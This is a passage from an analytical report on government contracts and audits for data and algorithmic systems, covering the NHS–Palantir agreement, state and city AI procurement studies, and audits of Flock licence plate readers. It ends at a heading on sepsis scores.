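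The main contract, NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* (2023), defines NHS data to include what the NHS supplies and any data Palantir must generate, store or transmit under the agreement. This covers most generated data, and arguably access logs if the contract requires Palantir to keep them. Under clause 16.2, Palantir may not use the data, or any "learning or insight derived from it", as the basis for a product or service, but it may collect statistics on how staff use the platform. Palantir's licence ends with the contract, and the company must then return or destroy the data, as the NHS chooses. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, these terms mean Palantir may not train a model on NHS data or market the data, even in anonymized form.

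Palantir keeps ownership of Foundry, the existing software on which the platform runs. According to NHS England's explainer, the NHS owns the products its own staff build and the material it commissions, including the Canonical Data Model, a data structure built for the platform. Clause 16.1 of the contract partly supports this by giving the NHS "Project Specific IPRs", the intellectual property rights specific to a project, except for any trade secrets or know-how they contain.

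But the same clause lists "Specially Written Software" among Palantir's property. The NHS has a perpetual, free licence to use and modify the software, including its trade secrets, and can pass that licence on to a replacement supplier. The clause therefore doesn't fully support the explainer's assurance that intellectual property for NHS-funded services remains with the NHS. In the United States, a state that paid for specially written benefits software with federal money would own it.

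The licence may also be less useful than it appears. The contract schedules, also published as NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement*, list only one software product, Foundry, which is a cloud subscription that lasts "For the Term". After that, the NHS could still modify the specially written software but would need a new Foundry subscription to run it. A replacement supplier would have to sign a confidentiality undertaking that covers source code, configuration details and test scripts. The template undertaking makes the new supplier liable for up to £10 million for a breach.

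Oversight rights improved between two successive contracts. Under the June 2023 transition contract, NHS England's *Order Form* (2023), the NHS could audit Palantir only once a year, and outsiders, probably including independent auditors, needed Palantir's written agreement to access the service. NHS staff also could not base decisions about individual patients on the output. The later contract lets NHS England appoint an auditor to inspect how Palantir processes personal data, subject to a separate schedule on audits. NHS England may also share Palantir's confidential information with Parliament and, under a duty of confidence, with that auditor.

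### How much the public could read

NHS England first published the contract on 22 December 2023, with large parts blacked out. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes heavily redacted Palantir FDP contract* (2024) reports redactions on 259 of 272 pages in the second of three files and on 164 of 242 in the third. The redactions covered most of the section on protecting personal data. *A win in the fight for transparency over Palantir's NHS data contract* (2024), by Good Law Project, a campaign group that brings legal cases, reports that 417 of 586 pages were completely blank. Digital Health's two figures add up to 423, probably because they include partly redacted pages.

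Patients' representatives worried about the effect on trust. *NHS England announce seven-year contract with Palantir worth £330m*, by use MY data, a network concerned with the use of patient data, describes a letter the group sent to NHS England's chief executive in January 2024. The group expected more patients to opt out of sharing their data, which would not affect the platform but would reduce the data available for research and planning.

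After Good Law Project took the first formal step towards a lawsuit, a fuller version of the contract appeared on 21 March 2024. The group credits its legal action for the release. Talora, a correspondent for the health-management journal HSJ, wrote that NHS chiefs had committed to publishing a less redacted version after criticism of the secrecy. The legal action and the criticism may both have contributed.

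The restored text makes the original redactions hard to understand. The section on personal data, now legible, mostly favours the NHS. It requires Palantir to report a data loss within 24 hours and to get consent before it brings in another processor or sends personal data abroad. Palantir could not have insisted on hiding these terms, because under clause 22 NHS England must consult the company but makes the final decision.

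The limits on Palantir's liability, including the limit for lost or damaged NHS data, are still redacted. One passage gives a hint, since it raises a figure from 150% to 200% if Palantir deliberately abandons the contract, but the amount the percentage applies to is blacked out. The "Supplier Solution" schedule is also missing in full. The software list describes Foundry's purpose only as "As set out in the Supplier Solution", so readers cannot find out from either document what the NHS bought Foundry to do.

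Good Law Project said after the second publication that the future use of patient data was still unclear. Waddell writes in *Sold on data*, a student report from April 2026, that Palantir's UK representative, Louis Mosley, has called resistance to the platform politically motivated and accused opponents of "putting ideology over patient care". The contract is clearer about Palantir's own use of the data than Good Law Project suggests, because clause 16.2 is strict, but only an audit could show whether Palantir complies.

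The critics have a stronger case on dependence, because products built on Foundry may need rewriting to work on another platform even if the NHS owns them. NHS England points out that it can export its data at any time, that its own staff build many of the national products, and that its initial commitment runs only until 2027. In April 2026 the health minister Zubir Ahmed told MPs that the platform would continue but that who holds the contract would be "open to question".

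### Differences from police contracts

The NHS and Flock contracts differ most in what the vendor may do with the data. Eugene gave Flock a perpetual licence to use anonymized images for its own products, while NHS England allowed Palantir no such use. The law is one likely reason, since patient records carry duties of confidence that mostly don't apply to images of passing cars. Bargaining power is probably another, since NHS England ran a competition for a contract worth hundreds of millions of pounds, whereas most cities start from Flock's standard agreement.

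The NHS also has better access to evidence of how well the system works. Everett's contract with Flock could make an accuracy report confidential, but the NHS contract excludes the supplier's performance from its definition of confidential information. Palantir must also supply NHS data in whatever format NHS England reasonably specifies, whereas Flock's online terms of December 2025 let Flock choose the format.

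Palantir can change its standard platform terms without the NHS's consent if it gives three months' written notice with a full list of the changes, but it may not materially change either side's liability this way. NHS England has six weeks to object to a change it reasonably expects to harm it. If the two sides can't resolve the objection within another three weeks, NHS England may end the contract immediately without paying compensation. Flock's February 2026 revision, which removed exceptions to its liability cap, would probably have needed the customer's consent under such a clause.

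Medicaid differs from both because the states own the custom code. A vendor therefore has little ground for refusing to show it to them, and the states' main difficulty is finding someone else to change it. The NHS does not own Foundry, so an NHS auditor who wants to see how it works internally must rely on the contract's access rights.

On software updates, the NHS contract is closer to Flock's. Palantir must give three months' notice of most new software, but not of updates to a cloud service, which Foundry is. If an update altered a waiting-list figure, an NHS investigator would need Palantir's release records to trace the cause. Clause 22.6 entitles the NHS to those records on request, normally within five working days. Palantir can refuse if providing them would cost more than the limit above which public bodies may refuse a freedom-of-information request.

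## Surveys of contracts and interviews with buyers and sellers

The Flock, Medicaid and NHS contracts differ widely in what they let the vendor keep, but a handful of contracts can't show which terms are typical or why officials accept them. To find out, researchers have to study many agencies, and they have no reliable list of the systems governments use to start with.

A 2023 California law requires state agencies to report each year whether they use high-risk automated systems to make decisions about people. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state surveyed nearly 200 agencies and none declared such a system, although California has used algorithms to predict whether prisoners will reoffend and to deny unemployment benefits to 600,000 people. The first survey therefore gave researchers no systems whose contracts they could sample. A second survey, released by June 2026, disclosed more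 but left several questions open, according to Stocktonia (2026).

### How common restrictive terms are

For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), law professors Brauneis and Goodman sent agencies in 23 states 42 public-records requests about six widely used predictive programs. They wanted to learn what policy choices the programs contained and whether the programs were useful and fair, but in almost every case they could not tell from the replies. They attributed this partly to overbroad claims of trade secrecy, but more to agencies' failure to create records in the first place, such as a statement of what a program was meant to achieve or how anyone had tested it.

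A records request shows what an outsider can obtain, which may be less than the agency holds. It also doesn't show why a record is missing. An agency that replies "no such record" may never have asked the vendor for it, or it may have asked and been refused.

The largest collection of contracts comes from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington. Its lawyers searched contracting databases in all 50 states, sent records requests to 47 agencies and interviewed officials. They found 621 state contracts for AI or automated decision systems, a category that includes programs that only apply fixed rules (Fergusson 2023, *Outsourced & Automated*).

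The figure of 621 overstates how many systems states had bought. Many entries are cooperative purchasing agreements, in which one state negotiates a master contract and others can order from it. All ten of Alabama's entries reappear under Alaska at the same prices, so an entry often shows only that a state could buy a system. The estimated value of $720 million assumes that every participating state orders each vendor's full range. One passage in EPIC's *Outsourced & Automated* says that agencies "paid" this sum, but the report's web page more accurately calls it the "total possible market reach".

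The list also misses many contracts. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, later identified more than 1,000 in California, Utah and Florida alone. Of the 47 agencies that received EPIC's requests, 21 sent no relevant documents.

The table lists each contract's vendor, system, purchasing route and estimated cost, but not its terms on data, which is the most important gap for this report. Fergusson writes that state AI contracts "often" fail to address what else a vendor may do with the data, but gives no figure. Readers can't tell from the table whether a perpetual licence like Flock's appears in a tenth of state contracts or in most of them. EPIC still draws on the review. In September 2026, Forbes (2026) referred back to it in *Protecting Privacy Through Stronger Procurement Policy* when arguing for stronger privacy rules in Maine's purchasing.

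Cooperative purchasing suggests that the same contract terms will apply in many states. One master agreement covers several vendors, including Aisera, whose chatbots are available to 40 states. The agreement restricts when a contractor may open an agency's data, but Fergusson points out that it does not specify who owns the inferences the system draws. That omission affects every state that orders under the agreement, unless the state negotiates an addendum. Illinois got better terms in a separate contract with Thomson Reuters, which gives the state exclusive ownership of all data the vendor creates under the contract.

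### Why cities sign

The best evidence on why buyers accept vendors' terms comes from the interviews mentioned earlier, in which city employees described cities acquiring AI through small purchases and software updates. For *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in technology or innovation departments, and a few were purchasing specialists.

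In many cases, no one had a chance to negotiate the terms. City rules let staff buy cheap software on a government payment card without a competitive process. "We subscribe to a mountain of stuff on our credit cards," one chief data officer said. The vendor's standard terms then apply, and a city lawyer may never see them.

Cities also "piggyback", or join a contract that another government has already signed, often without renegotiating it. One chief information officer said that cities had strong incentives to use state contracts because the state had already obtained a low price and checked compliance. A city that joins a state contract also takes on its data clauses.

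Other contracts had no AI terms because the buyers did not know AI was involved. One city hired a firm to grade its streets to help allocate construction money, and later discovered that a proprietary model had assigned the grades. The contract was for a professional service, not software. Vendors often did not announce AI features they added to existing programs, and one privacy manager said the city had no standard clause requiring notice.

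Cities that asked vendors questions often got no answers. Vendors refused to say what data had trained a model, how accurate it was for different demographic groups, or whether they would train their own models on what city employees typed into it. Some called this information proprietary, and others stopped replying to emails. When a city asked one vendor to help check whether staff were entering sensitive information into the vendor's tool, the vendor cited contract language that made such reviews the city's job.

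Employees blamed their weak bargaining position. One said vendors were willing to walk away from a contract because they could easily sell to another city. In one exception, a vendor whose software counted visitors to public buildings agreed to a request to stop using live video and trained its model on other data. The request may have succeeded because it concerned residents' privacy and did not require the vendor to reveal how its model worked.

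Cities have tried to bargain together through the GovAI Coalition, which represents about 350 governments and publishes template documents, including questions for vendors. Several of the seven cities belonged to it, but none used the templates unchanged. One employee thought the list of questions was too long and cut it to the ten most important. If many cities do the same, vendors will face different demands from each, and the coalition will lose some of its leverage.

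Johnson and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and referrals, and they acknowledge that the sample leans towards large cities whose leaders were already interested in AI. Even so, four of the seven had not changed their purchasing practices for AI. Smaller and less interested cities probably negotiate less, so the study is more likely to understate than overstate how often buyers accept standard terms. It cannot estimate that rate, and it includes only the buyers' account of the refusals.

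### What federal officials said about data rights

Federal agencies have more money and more lawyers than cities, but they describe similar problems. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, including 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025. It also interviewed officials at those four agencies and at the Department of Commerce. Officials at all five said that protecting government data and intellectual property was a problem, as was a shortage of technical experts.

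The five agencies' agreement is partly a result of GAO's method. GAO picked the problems that most of the agencies had raised, grouped them into six areas, and then confirmed that each area was an issue at all five. It did not rank the areas. Because GAO chose the 13 acquisitions for variety, the results can't be generalized to federal purchasing as a whole.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a model that estimated building damage from aerial images. FEMA officials said they could not share its output with the federal and state partners who would use it in a disaster, because the agency had not obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract.

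FEMA faced a different limit with a second system, which helped communities draft plans for reducing disaster risk. To meet its deadlines, the agency used an existing contract instead of negotiating a new one. As with the cities that piggyback, this saved time but restricted the AI terms the agency could add. Officials said they could not require the vendor to test the system after the award.

Officials on the longer-running projects said the government should prioritise owning data over acquiring the algorithms. Maven, a military programme that looks for potential targets in satellite and other images, included more specific data-ownership terms in its later contracts. Its staff had held a two-day meeting on data rights with legal, programme and contracting personnel, but said afterwards that they still needed more training on the clauses.

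GAO and EPIC differ on whether an agency should buy AI as a product or rent it as a service. EPIC prefers products, because an agency that never has direct access to a system can't easily investigate its errors. GAO found that a service is often preferable, since models need continual checking and updating. Officials who ran some of the most sophisticated systems also told GAO that the quality of the vendor's service mattered more than the algorithm. Both arguments are reasonable, but when an agency rents a service, the vendor normally runs the system and holds the records, so the agency depends much more on its contract for access to logs and past outputs.

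None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned from these purchases, including which contract terms had worked. Officials at all five said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. GAO recommended that the four agencies collect such lessons, and all agreed.

### The sellers' side

Sellers may have better reasons for refusing than the plain self-interest that buyers' accounts suggest. Andrew Bowne, a lawyer serving in the US military, surveyed decision-makers at AI companies and then interviewed some of them for his 2023 doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*. The companies varied in size, maturity, location and experience of defence work. Bowne found that they saw the Defense Department as an attractive customer despite its contract law. They preferred terms that both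 sides negotiated and could revise as the work went on, and disliked fixed requirements and rules with no equivalent in commercial contracts.

A standard clause that demands broad rights over data and models is a fixed requirement of this kind. Judging by their general preferences, the companies would probably dislike it even if they would grant some of the rights individually. The thesis also concerns military buyers, who often want companies to develop new technology with them, whereas a police department usually buys a finished product.

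The city interviews suggest a commercial reason. One employee said that vendors want a "turn-key" product they can sell everywhere, and that few will train a model on one city's data. Keeping separate data rules for each customer would be expensive for a vendor with hundreds of them. Flock made a similar argument for its perpetual licence.

Vendors may also be unable to promise what a city asks. One city required officials to make a reasonable effort to ensure that their use of AI did not infringe intellectual property law. A generative AI vendor replied that this requirement ruled it out. The department's leader wondered whether the standard was too high or the technology too risky. If the vendor did not know exactly what was in its training data, it could not have given an honest assurance of compliance, even under a contract that gave the city stronger rights.

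GAO adds that companies new to federal work may worry about their intellectual property, and that agreements outside the normal purchasing rules can give them more flexibility. It also warns that such agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency. The terms that attract these companies may therefore also leave the agency with less to inspect.

### Missing rights or missing staff

There is good evidence for a rival explanation, that agencies fail to oversee AI because they lack people who can do it, whatever their contracts allow. Most of the cities with privacy staff employed two to five people to review all technology purchases, and several had also made them responsible for AI. One privacy manager described asking a vendor for a standard measure of a model's accuracy and having nobody who could judge whether the answer was good. A city in that position would gain little from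 a right to inspect the model.

The same pattern appears where governments had the rights or the information they needed. States that own their Medicaid software still depend on Deloitte to change it. FEMA staff noticed that the damage model did not reliably distinguish between types of dwelling. No contract term prevented them from recording the problem, but GAO found that they had not, so colleagues elsewhere may not learn of it.

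Michigan's unemployment system MiDAS, which falsely accused more than 40,000 people of fraud, is a less clear case. The state's contract let it audit the vendor's data security, and Fergusson concludes that such a clause does not adequately protect against wrong decisions. But the state presumably held the claimants' files, so its staff could have compared a sample of the accusations with those files without an audit right. A broader audit clause would have helped most in finding out why the software made the errors.

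Staffing can't explain other cases. Some of the employees vendors refused were specialists who knew exactly what they wanted, such as accuracy figures for separate demographic groups. One city evaluated its gunshot detection service without the vendor's help by developing its own performance measures. Skilled staff can do this when they have the system's alerts and some independent record of what happened, but they can't work out from the alerts what data trained the model or recover a log the vendor has deleted.

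Agencies' staffing and their contractual rights also affect each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Fergusson argues that state agencies agree to terms that favour vendors because they lack the expertise and resources to challenge them. Maven's later contracts fit this account, since their data terms became more specific as the programme gained experience. If this is right, agencies lack some rights because they lacked expert staff when they signed. Hiring an expert two years later would not secure those rights until the contract came up for renewal.

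None of these studies can measure the two causes separately. Interviewees report the obstacles they have met, so an official who never asked for a log cannot report being refused one. The cities in the sample of Johnson and colleagues were unusually interested in AI, so they probably asked more questions and met more refusals than a typical city, which would make vendor secrecy look more important than it is nationally. Officials also have an interest in telling researchers that their departments need more staff, which may bias the results the other way. Brauneis and Goodman looked at replies to records requests instead and also found that secrecy was not the largest obstacle, but their requests tested what the public could see, not what the agencies could.

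A better test would compare agencies with similar staff but different contracts for the same product, such as the police forces that use Flock. A researcher could ask each force for the same month of search logs and the same accuracy check, and record whether the force had the right to them, whether anyone there could produce them, and how long that took.

Until someone does this, the most plausible reading is that many checks never begin because of staff shortages, and some of those that do begin fail because of missing rights. Missing rights are probably the rarer problem, but they are harder to fix when an incident comes to light, because an agency can borrow an expert within weeks but can't obtain records that nobody kept.

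## What official auditors could and could not check

Official auditors have come closest to running such a test, because they can log in to an agency's systems and demand its records. Between May 2025 and July 2026, officials in Texas, Illinois and California reported on five audits of licence plate readers. When the auditors could not check something, it was usually because nobody had kept the relevant records or read them. Contract terms prevented checks less often, but none of the city auditors described inspecting a vendor's own servers, where those terms would matter most.

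### Austin's missing scans

In September 2022 Austin's city council let the police bring back licence plate readers for a one-year trial. The police had to delete plate data after seven days and could share it only in narrow circumstances. They also had to audit the programme every quarter, and the city auditor had to check those audits. The trial began in March 2024 with 40 fixed Flock cameras. That September the police acquired more than 200 vehicle-mounted cameras from Axon, which also supplies their body cameras.

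The council wanted to know how many plates the system had scanned. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader* (2025) could report only the police's estimates and the part the auditors were able to verify.

| Quarter of the trial | Police estimate of all scans | Flock scans verified | Axon scans verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13,790,311 | None | Not yet in use |
| Second | 23,623,874 | None | Not yet in use |
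| Third | 37,697,936 | None | 10,975,751 |

The estimates add up to about 75 million scans, of which the auditors verified 11 million, all of them Axon's. Nobody can now check the remaining 85%, roughly 64 million scans. Even the verified number is a poor measure of traffic, because a patrol car stuck behind another vehicle may record the same plate many times, while a Flock camera records each passing vehicle once.

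The city itself had set the seven-day deletion rule, to protect drivers' privacy. The police had to pull the scan records from Flock every week or lose them. They missed some of these pulls, which left gaps of half a day to several weeks in the records. The auditors blamed poor scheduling and a misunderstanding of the deletion period.

The police wrote in their reply that, before the launch, Flock had said it would keep the scan metadata for 30 days. At their first quarterly audit, they found only seven days of it. They asked Flock to deliver the data automatically, which the company could not do at first. Complete weekly deliveries began on 11 November 2024, partway through the third quarter, and the police reported no later gaps that they had caused.

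Nobody disputed Austin's right to these records, so stronger ownership terms would not have preserved them. But the city could have kept a running total for years without breaking its own privacy rule, because a count contains no plate numbers.

The auditors had more success with traffic stops, because the police held the paperwork. They read all 286 forms that officers had completed after an alert led them to stop a car or try to, and found no unjustified stop. But officers write these forms about their own conduct, and most of the system's 13,122 matches led to no form. If a camera misread a plate and no officer acted on the alert, the error would not appear in the audit.

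The police had to file public information requests with the county and district attorneys to find out which arrests had led to prosecutions. The resulting delay did not involve a vendor. The police's risk managers also learned late that colleagues had shared plate data with three outside agencies.

### The Austin contract

The auditors also read the city's contract with Flock. Section 4.4 gives Flock a perpetual licence over anonymized data, much like the one in Eugene's contract, and lists "crime prevention efforts" as a permitted use. Flock must remove personal identifying information, but the contract does not define that term. The auditors warned that Flock could keep parts of a scan beyond seven days and that other police forces might then use them to investigate protests, abortions or immigration status, all of which the council had ruled out.

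This warning is based on the wording alone. The auditors reported no case in which Flock had kept or shared such data, but they could not have ruled this out without access to Flock's storage. They also assumed that the law requires Flock to give useful data to any police force that asks, but a company can usually insist on a subpoena or a warrant.

Another part of section 4.4 conflicts more directly with the council's rules. It lets Flock disclose the city's data, including footage, to give "law enforcement" search access for investigations. The wording does not limit this access to Austin's police, so other agencies could search the data without re-identifying it during the seven days before deletion.

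In the summary of its report, the Austin Office of the City Auditor advised the city to change the contract. But the formal recommendation covers only the police's internal audits, and the police chief's reply does not mention the contract. The city therefore got a written plan to improve data pulls but none to change the licence.

### Federal access in Illinois

In June 2025, Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias ordered an audit of data sharing through Flock. His office had pushed for a 2023 state law that bars sharing license plate data with police who are investigating out-of-state abortions or undocumented immigrants. Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* traces the audit to reports that Texas police had searched plate data across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The search included police data from Mount Prospect, a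 Chicago suburb, whose police chief said he had not known that his department had opted in to the search feature.

The office examined a sample of 12 local agencies. On 25 August it announced that US Customs and Border Protection had gained access to Illinois cameras through a pilot programme with Flock. Giannoulias ordered Flock to shut off the access. According to the announcement, republished by Citizen Newspaper Group as *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*, Flock's leadership did not know about the pilot. The office did not say whether local police knew.

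It is hard to judge how thorough the audit was. *Giannoulias* (Miller, 2025), a roundup of the coverage, notes that a spokeswoman declined to discuss the 12 agencies because the investigation was continuing. Outsiders cannot estimate how many Illinois police forces were exposed without knowing how the office chose those agencies.

Other evidence suggests the exposure was wide. Miller's roundup cites search logs that police in Boulder, Colorado, released to an activist. The logs show that CBP ran at least 118 searches between 13 May and 13 June 2025, each covering at least 6,315 camera networks. One city's log could therefore reveal searches that also reached thousands of other places.

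On the day of the announcement, Flock's chief executive admitted in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (Langley, 2025) that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate. Flock had run limited pilots with CBP and Homeland Security Investigations, another federal agency, to combat human trafficking and fentanyl distribution. "We clearly communicated poorly," he wrote, adding that Flock had not created separate permissions for federal users. The company had paused the pilots the week before. He said it would label federal users as federal in every sharing request and audit, and exclude them from statewide and nationwide searches.

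Langley also wrote that Flock had reconstructed events from the same audit logs that its customers use. If so, Illinois police forces could have found CBP's searches themselves, but they would probably have had to spot the agency's name in a long list, because the system did not yet put federal users in a separate category.

Flock disputed that it had broken Illinois law, according to Biometric Update's *LAPD’s withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight*. The audit leaves some room for argument because the law concerns the purpose of a search, and the Associated Press noted that Giannoulias did not say CBP had been looking for immigration-related information. A log that shows who searched may not show why, especially if officers can type any reason they like.

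The problem extended beyond one vendor. Within weeks the office found that police in Forest Park, another Illinois suburb, were sharing plate data with CBP. Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data* reports that the state told Motorola Solutions, a rival of Flock, to help the department turn off the sharing.

### Unread and missing logs in Mountain View

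The Mountain View police could have found most of their problem in existing records. The logs of the 600,000 unauthorized searches by other Californian agencies covered December 2024 to December 2025. By then the city had approved about 75 agencies, so an auditor only needed to compare that list with the names in the logs. The department made random checks on outside access but largely audited its own officers, as the police chief, Mike Canfield, acknowledged in Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026).

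The newspaper asked for the search records in July 2025. The police turned off the statewide search on 5 January 2026.

Some of the evidence about the nationwide searches of 2024, by contrast, did not exist. The surviving records show which federal agencies searched but not what they found. Flock also kept no log of settings changes when the first camera was installed, so nobody can establish who turned on the nationwide search.

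The city blames Flock, but a Flock spokeswoman told the local press that settings "are always under the control of the agency", according to Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (2026). Canfield told the council that Flock had never shown the department such a setting or mentioned it. Both accounts could be true if the software came with the search already switched on. KTVU's *2 Bay Area mayors disagree over ending Flock surveillance contracts* reports that another Flock spokesperson did not answer when asked directly how the mistake had happened.

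In a letter to residents, *Message Regarding Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Pilot Program*, Canfield (2026) complained of the vendor's "lack of proactive disclosure". Neighbouring Palo Alto had a similar experience. San José Spotlight reported that the city's data was open to nationwide searches until October 2024 and that its police found out in December 2025. An audit right would not have recovered a log that Flock never created. A duty to log every settings change and notify the customer would have prevented the dispute, or at least settled it.

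Even a complete search log could not show Mountain View what other police departments did with the results. El Cajon's police, for example, were on Mountain View's approved list and ran about 7,000 searches in a year. California's attorney general was already suing them for allegedly passing plate data to more than 100 agencies in other states, but Mountain View removed them only after the newspaper asked about El Cajon.

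The city also withheld the "reason" field from the records it released, so the newspaper could not check the purpose of any search. Canfield's first review found nothing that "jumped off the page". Los Angeles's inspector general later cited a 2026 Mountain View audit that found terms such as "ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency.

Dayton, Ohio, also could not tell how many of the searches that outside agencies ran for immigration-related reasons had returned one of its images. Biometric Update reports that these agencies ran about 7,100 such searches through a system that could include Dayton's cameras, and that Border Patrol ran 3,703 of them. A former police commander had switched on automatic sharing without setting up the reviews that the city's rules required. The police chief called this a departmental failure and not a fault in the cameras.

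### Los Angeles and the 32.3% error rate

In July 2026 several news outlets reported on an audit of licence plate readers in Los Angeles. Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* attributed a 32.3% error rate to Flock's cameras. That percentage does not appear in the audit itself, LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026). The inspector general, who reports to the civilian police commission, counted outcomes for August and September 2025. Officers confirmed 161 alerts as correct plate matches but later found that the vehicles were not stolen, and 337 alerts led to the recovery of a stolen vehicle. The percentage comes from dividing the first number by the sum of both:

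161 ÷ (161 + 337) = 161 ÷ 498 = 32.3%

Flock's cameras produced none of these alerts. The Los Angeles police used about 1,500 Axon cameras inside patrol cars, 138 Flock cameras on poles, and Motorola cameras on poles, trailers and the roofs of 140 cars. The inspector general had outcomes only for the Axon alerts, so the percentage does not describe the whole programme, although Biometric Update presents the 161 alerts as covering all of it.

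The calculation also leaves out most alerts. The Axon cameras flagged 5,911 different plates over the two months, and for 4,575 of them officers chose "no action taken" or recorded nothing. The 161 cases are 2.7% of all flagged plates, but that is not the error rate either, because nobody checked how many of the cars that officers ignored were stolen.

The errors came mainly from the hot lists, since the officers had confirmed that the cameras read these plates correctly. A plate stays on the state's list until the police force that entered it removes it. Entries from the county sheriff have no expiry date, while manual entries by the Los Angeles police lapse after three days. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* quotes the department's explanation that other jurisdictions or vehicle owners are often slow to clear a recovered car. The inspector general also cited late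 updates but did not count how many of the 161 cases they caused. None of these causes depends on who owns the data. 404 Media's headline goes further than the audit, which does not establish that police stopped all 161 drivers.

### What Los Angeles could not produce

The inspector general could not measure outcomes properly because neither vendor's system was set up to record them. Motorola's roof cameras store no outcomes. Axon's application lets an officer pick a single outcome from a list and enters "no action taken" if the officer picks nothing. When several cars reached the same scene, their officers often recorded different results. The inspector general found 1,182 alerts whose recorded outcome did not fit what had happened. The categories in the audit overlap so much that the four largest add up to 6,255, more than the number of flagged plates.

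The inspector general had a better source for arrests. Staff confirmed 74 arrests from 68 stops by watching body-camera recordings and reading the incident reports. The recordings existed regardless of what the plate reader software saved.

The department's contract with Axon makes the department the "sole and exclusive owner" of the data. The inspector general could therefore get everything Axon held, but that was not enough to answer the question.

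Other terms were weak or absent. Officers could not search Axon's images by plate number in Axon's own storage, so they searched them through Flock's application. The police had no written agreement with either company on how to secure the data there, so the inspector general could not determine how much of Axon's data Flock could see. This was the only case in the five audits where missing paperwork clearly prevented an answer, although Flock's technical records might have supplied one.

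The department's two agreements with Flock contradicted each other on who owned the data. One, from June 2023, let Flock use the data for any purpose. The other covered 50 cameras that Flock lent the city after the Palisades fire of January 2025. It named the police as sole owner of the data but allowed Flock to anonymize the data and use it to improve its services. It had no provision for a data breach, and the space for the city attorney's signature was blank.

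The department had also failed to make checks that it was allowed to make. Its policy called for periodic audits of who used the plate data, but its audit division had issued only one report, in 2022. Technology staff reviewed officers' search terms every month but did not document the results. Nobody regularly checked the searches of the 15 outside agencies with access. The Motorola contract allows a yearly audit of the company's privacy and security programme, but the inspector general does not mention the department ever doing one. In 2020, California's state auditor had advised the department to put data safeguards into its vendor contracts.

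The LAPD Office of the Inspector General recommended that the department stop adding cameras and signing contracts until the public had been heard and the department had reassessed its vendors. The office also recommended that every vendor, including one that lends equipment for free, have a formal contract approved by the police commission, with enforceable rules on security, privacy, access, retention and auditing. The list does not include ownership, perhaps because the department already formally owned much of its data. The other recommendations were annual audits of access and a standard way of recording stops that follow an alert. The department let its Flock agreement lapse that month.

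### Audits that used the logs

Pasadena, also in California, reported in March 2026 that an audit had found no misuse. According to Pasadena Now's *Audit Finds No Misuse of Pasadena Police Flock License Plate Reader System* (2026), the searches were tied to legitimate police work, the system had logged every search, and no federal agency had gained access during the audit period. This is evidence that a police force can oversee a Flock system under ordinary conditions. It is weaker evidence that nobody misused the system, because an officer who looks up a former partner can enter a plausible reason. The article does not give the number of searches, the dates, or who carried out the audit.

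Elsewhere, the same kind of log has exposed misconduct. In August 2026, the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees accused of searching for friends and family and of letting an outside officer use the city's cameras. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that the department learned of the misuse through Flock's audit function, which was then voluntary. In San Francisco, a routine police audit found that a California state agency had run improper searches. Flock's spokesperson said in KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* that the audit logs were "exactly what enabled SFPD to identify the issue". That is a fair point, and it also applies to the months when Mountain View had logs but did not read them.

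### Contract terms, system design and neglect

| Audit | Contract terms | System design | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, 2025 | Licence did not define what Flock must remove from scans | No lasting count of scans; no automatic delivery at first | Police missed data pulls |
| Illinois, 2025 | No obstacle reported | No separate permissions for federal users | One police chief did not know his force had opted in to outside searches |
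| Mountain View, 2026 | No obstacle reported | No log of changed settings; no record of search results | Police did not compare outside searches with the approved list |
| Los Angeles, 2026 | No written terms for Axon data in Flock's system | Outcomes of alerts missing or unreliable | One formal audit of access; partners' searches unchecked |
| Pasadena, 2026 | No obstacle reported | No obstacle reported | No obstacle reported |

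The column for contract terms is nearly empty partly because the auditors were asking how police used the cameras, and they mostly needed the agency's own records to answer that. Austin's auditors came closest to asking what the vendor did with the data, but they had only the contract to rely on. To verify that Flock had deleted a scan, or had not trained a model on it, an auditor would need a right to inspect the company's systems.

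A buyer can use the contract to prevent some design faults. Mountain View could not make Flock's software log changes to its settings, but it could have refused to sign without such a log. Austin's police needed Flock to change the software so that officers had to enter a case number before each search, and in May 2025 Flock expected to deliver this by October. A buyer has the most influence over such features before it signs, but it may not yet know which records it will need.

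In August 2026 Flock announced changes that deal with some of the neglect. Rankin and Lauer report that by 1 January every police customer must use a tool that flags unusual searches and locks out the user until the agency has reviewed them. Officers must enter a code that ties each search to a case. The ACLU called most of the package "retreads" of inadequate measures, but thought shorter retention could be a step in the right direction.

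Flock is cutting its standard retention period from 30 days to seven, the period Austin had chosen. This improves drivers' privacy but gives auditors less time to check the records. Unless Flock also stores a count of scans without the plates, any city that wants a yearly total will have to collect the numbers every week.

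## Independent tests with and without the model

None of the city auditors ran a vendor's software on cases they chose themselves. Journalists, hospital researchers and a Dutch research institute have more directly tested systems that score patients and benefit claimants. Some had the whole model, some had only its scores, and one group had neither.

### Epic's sepsis scores

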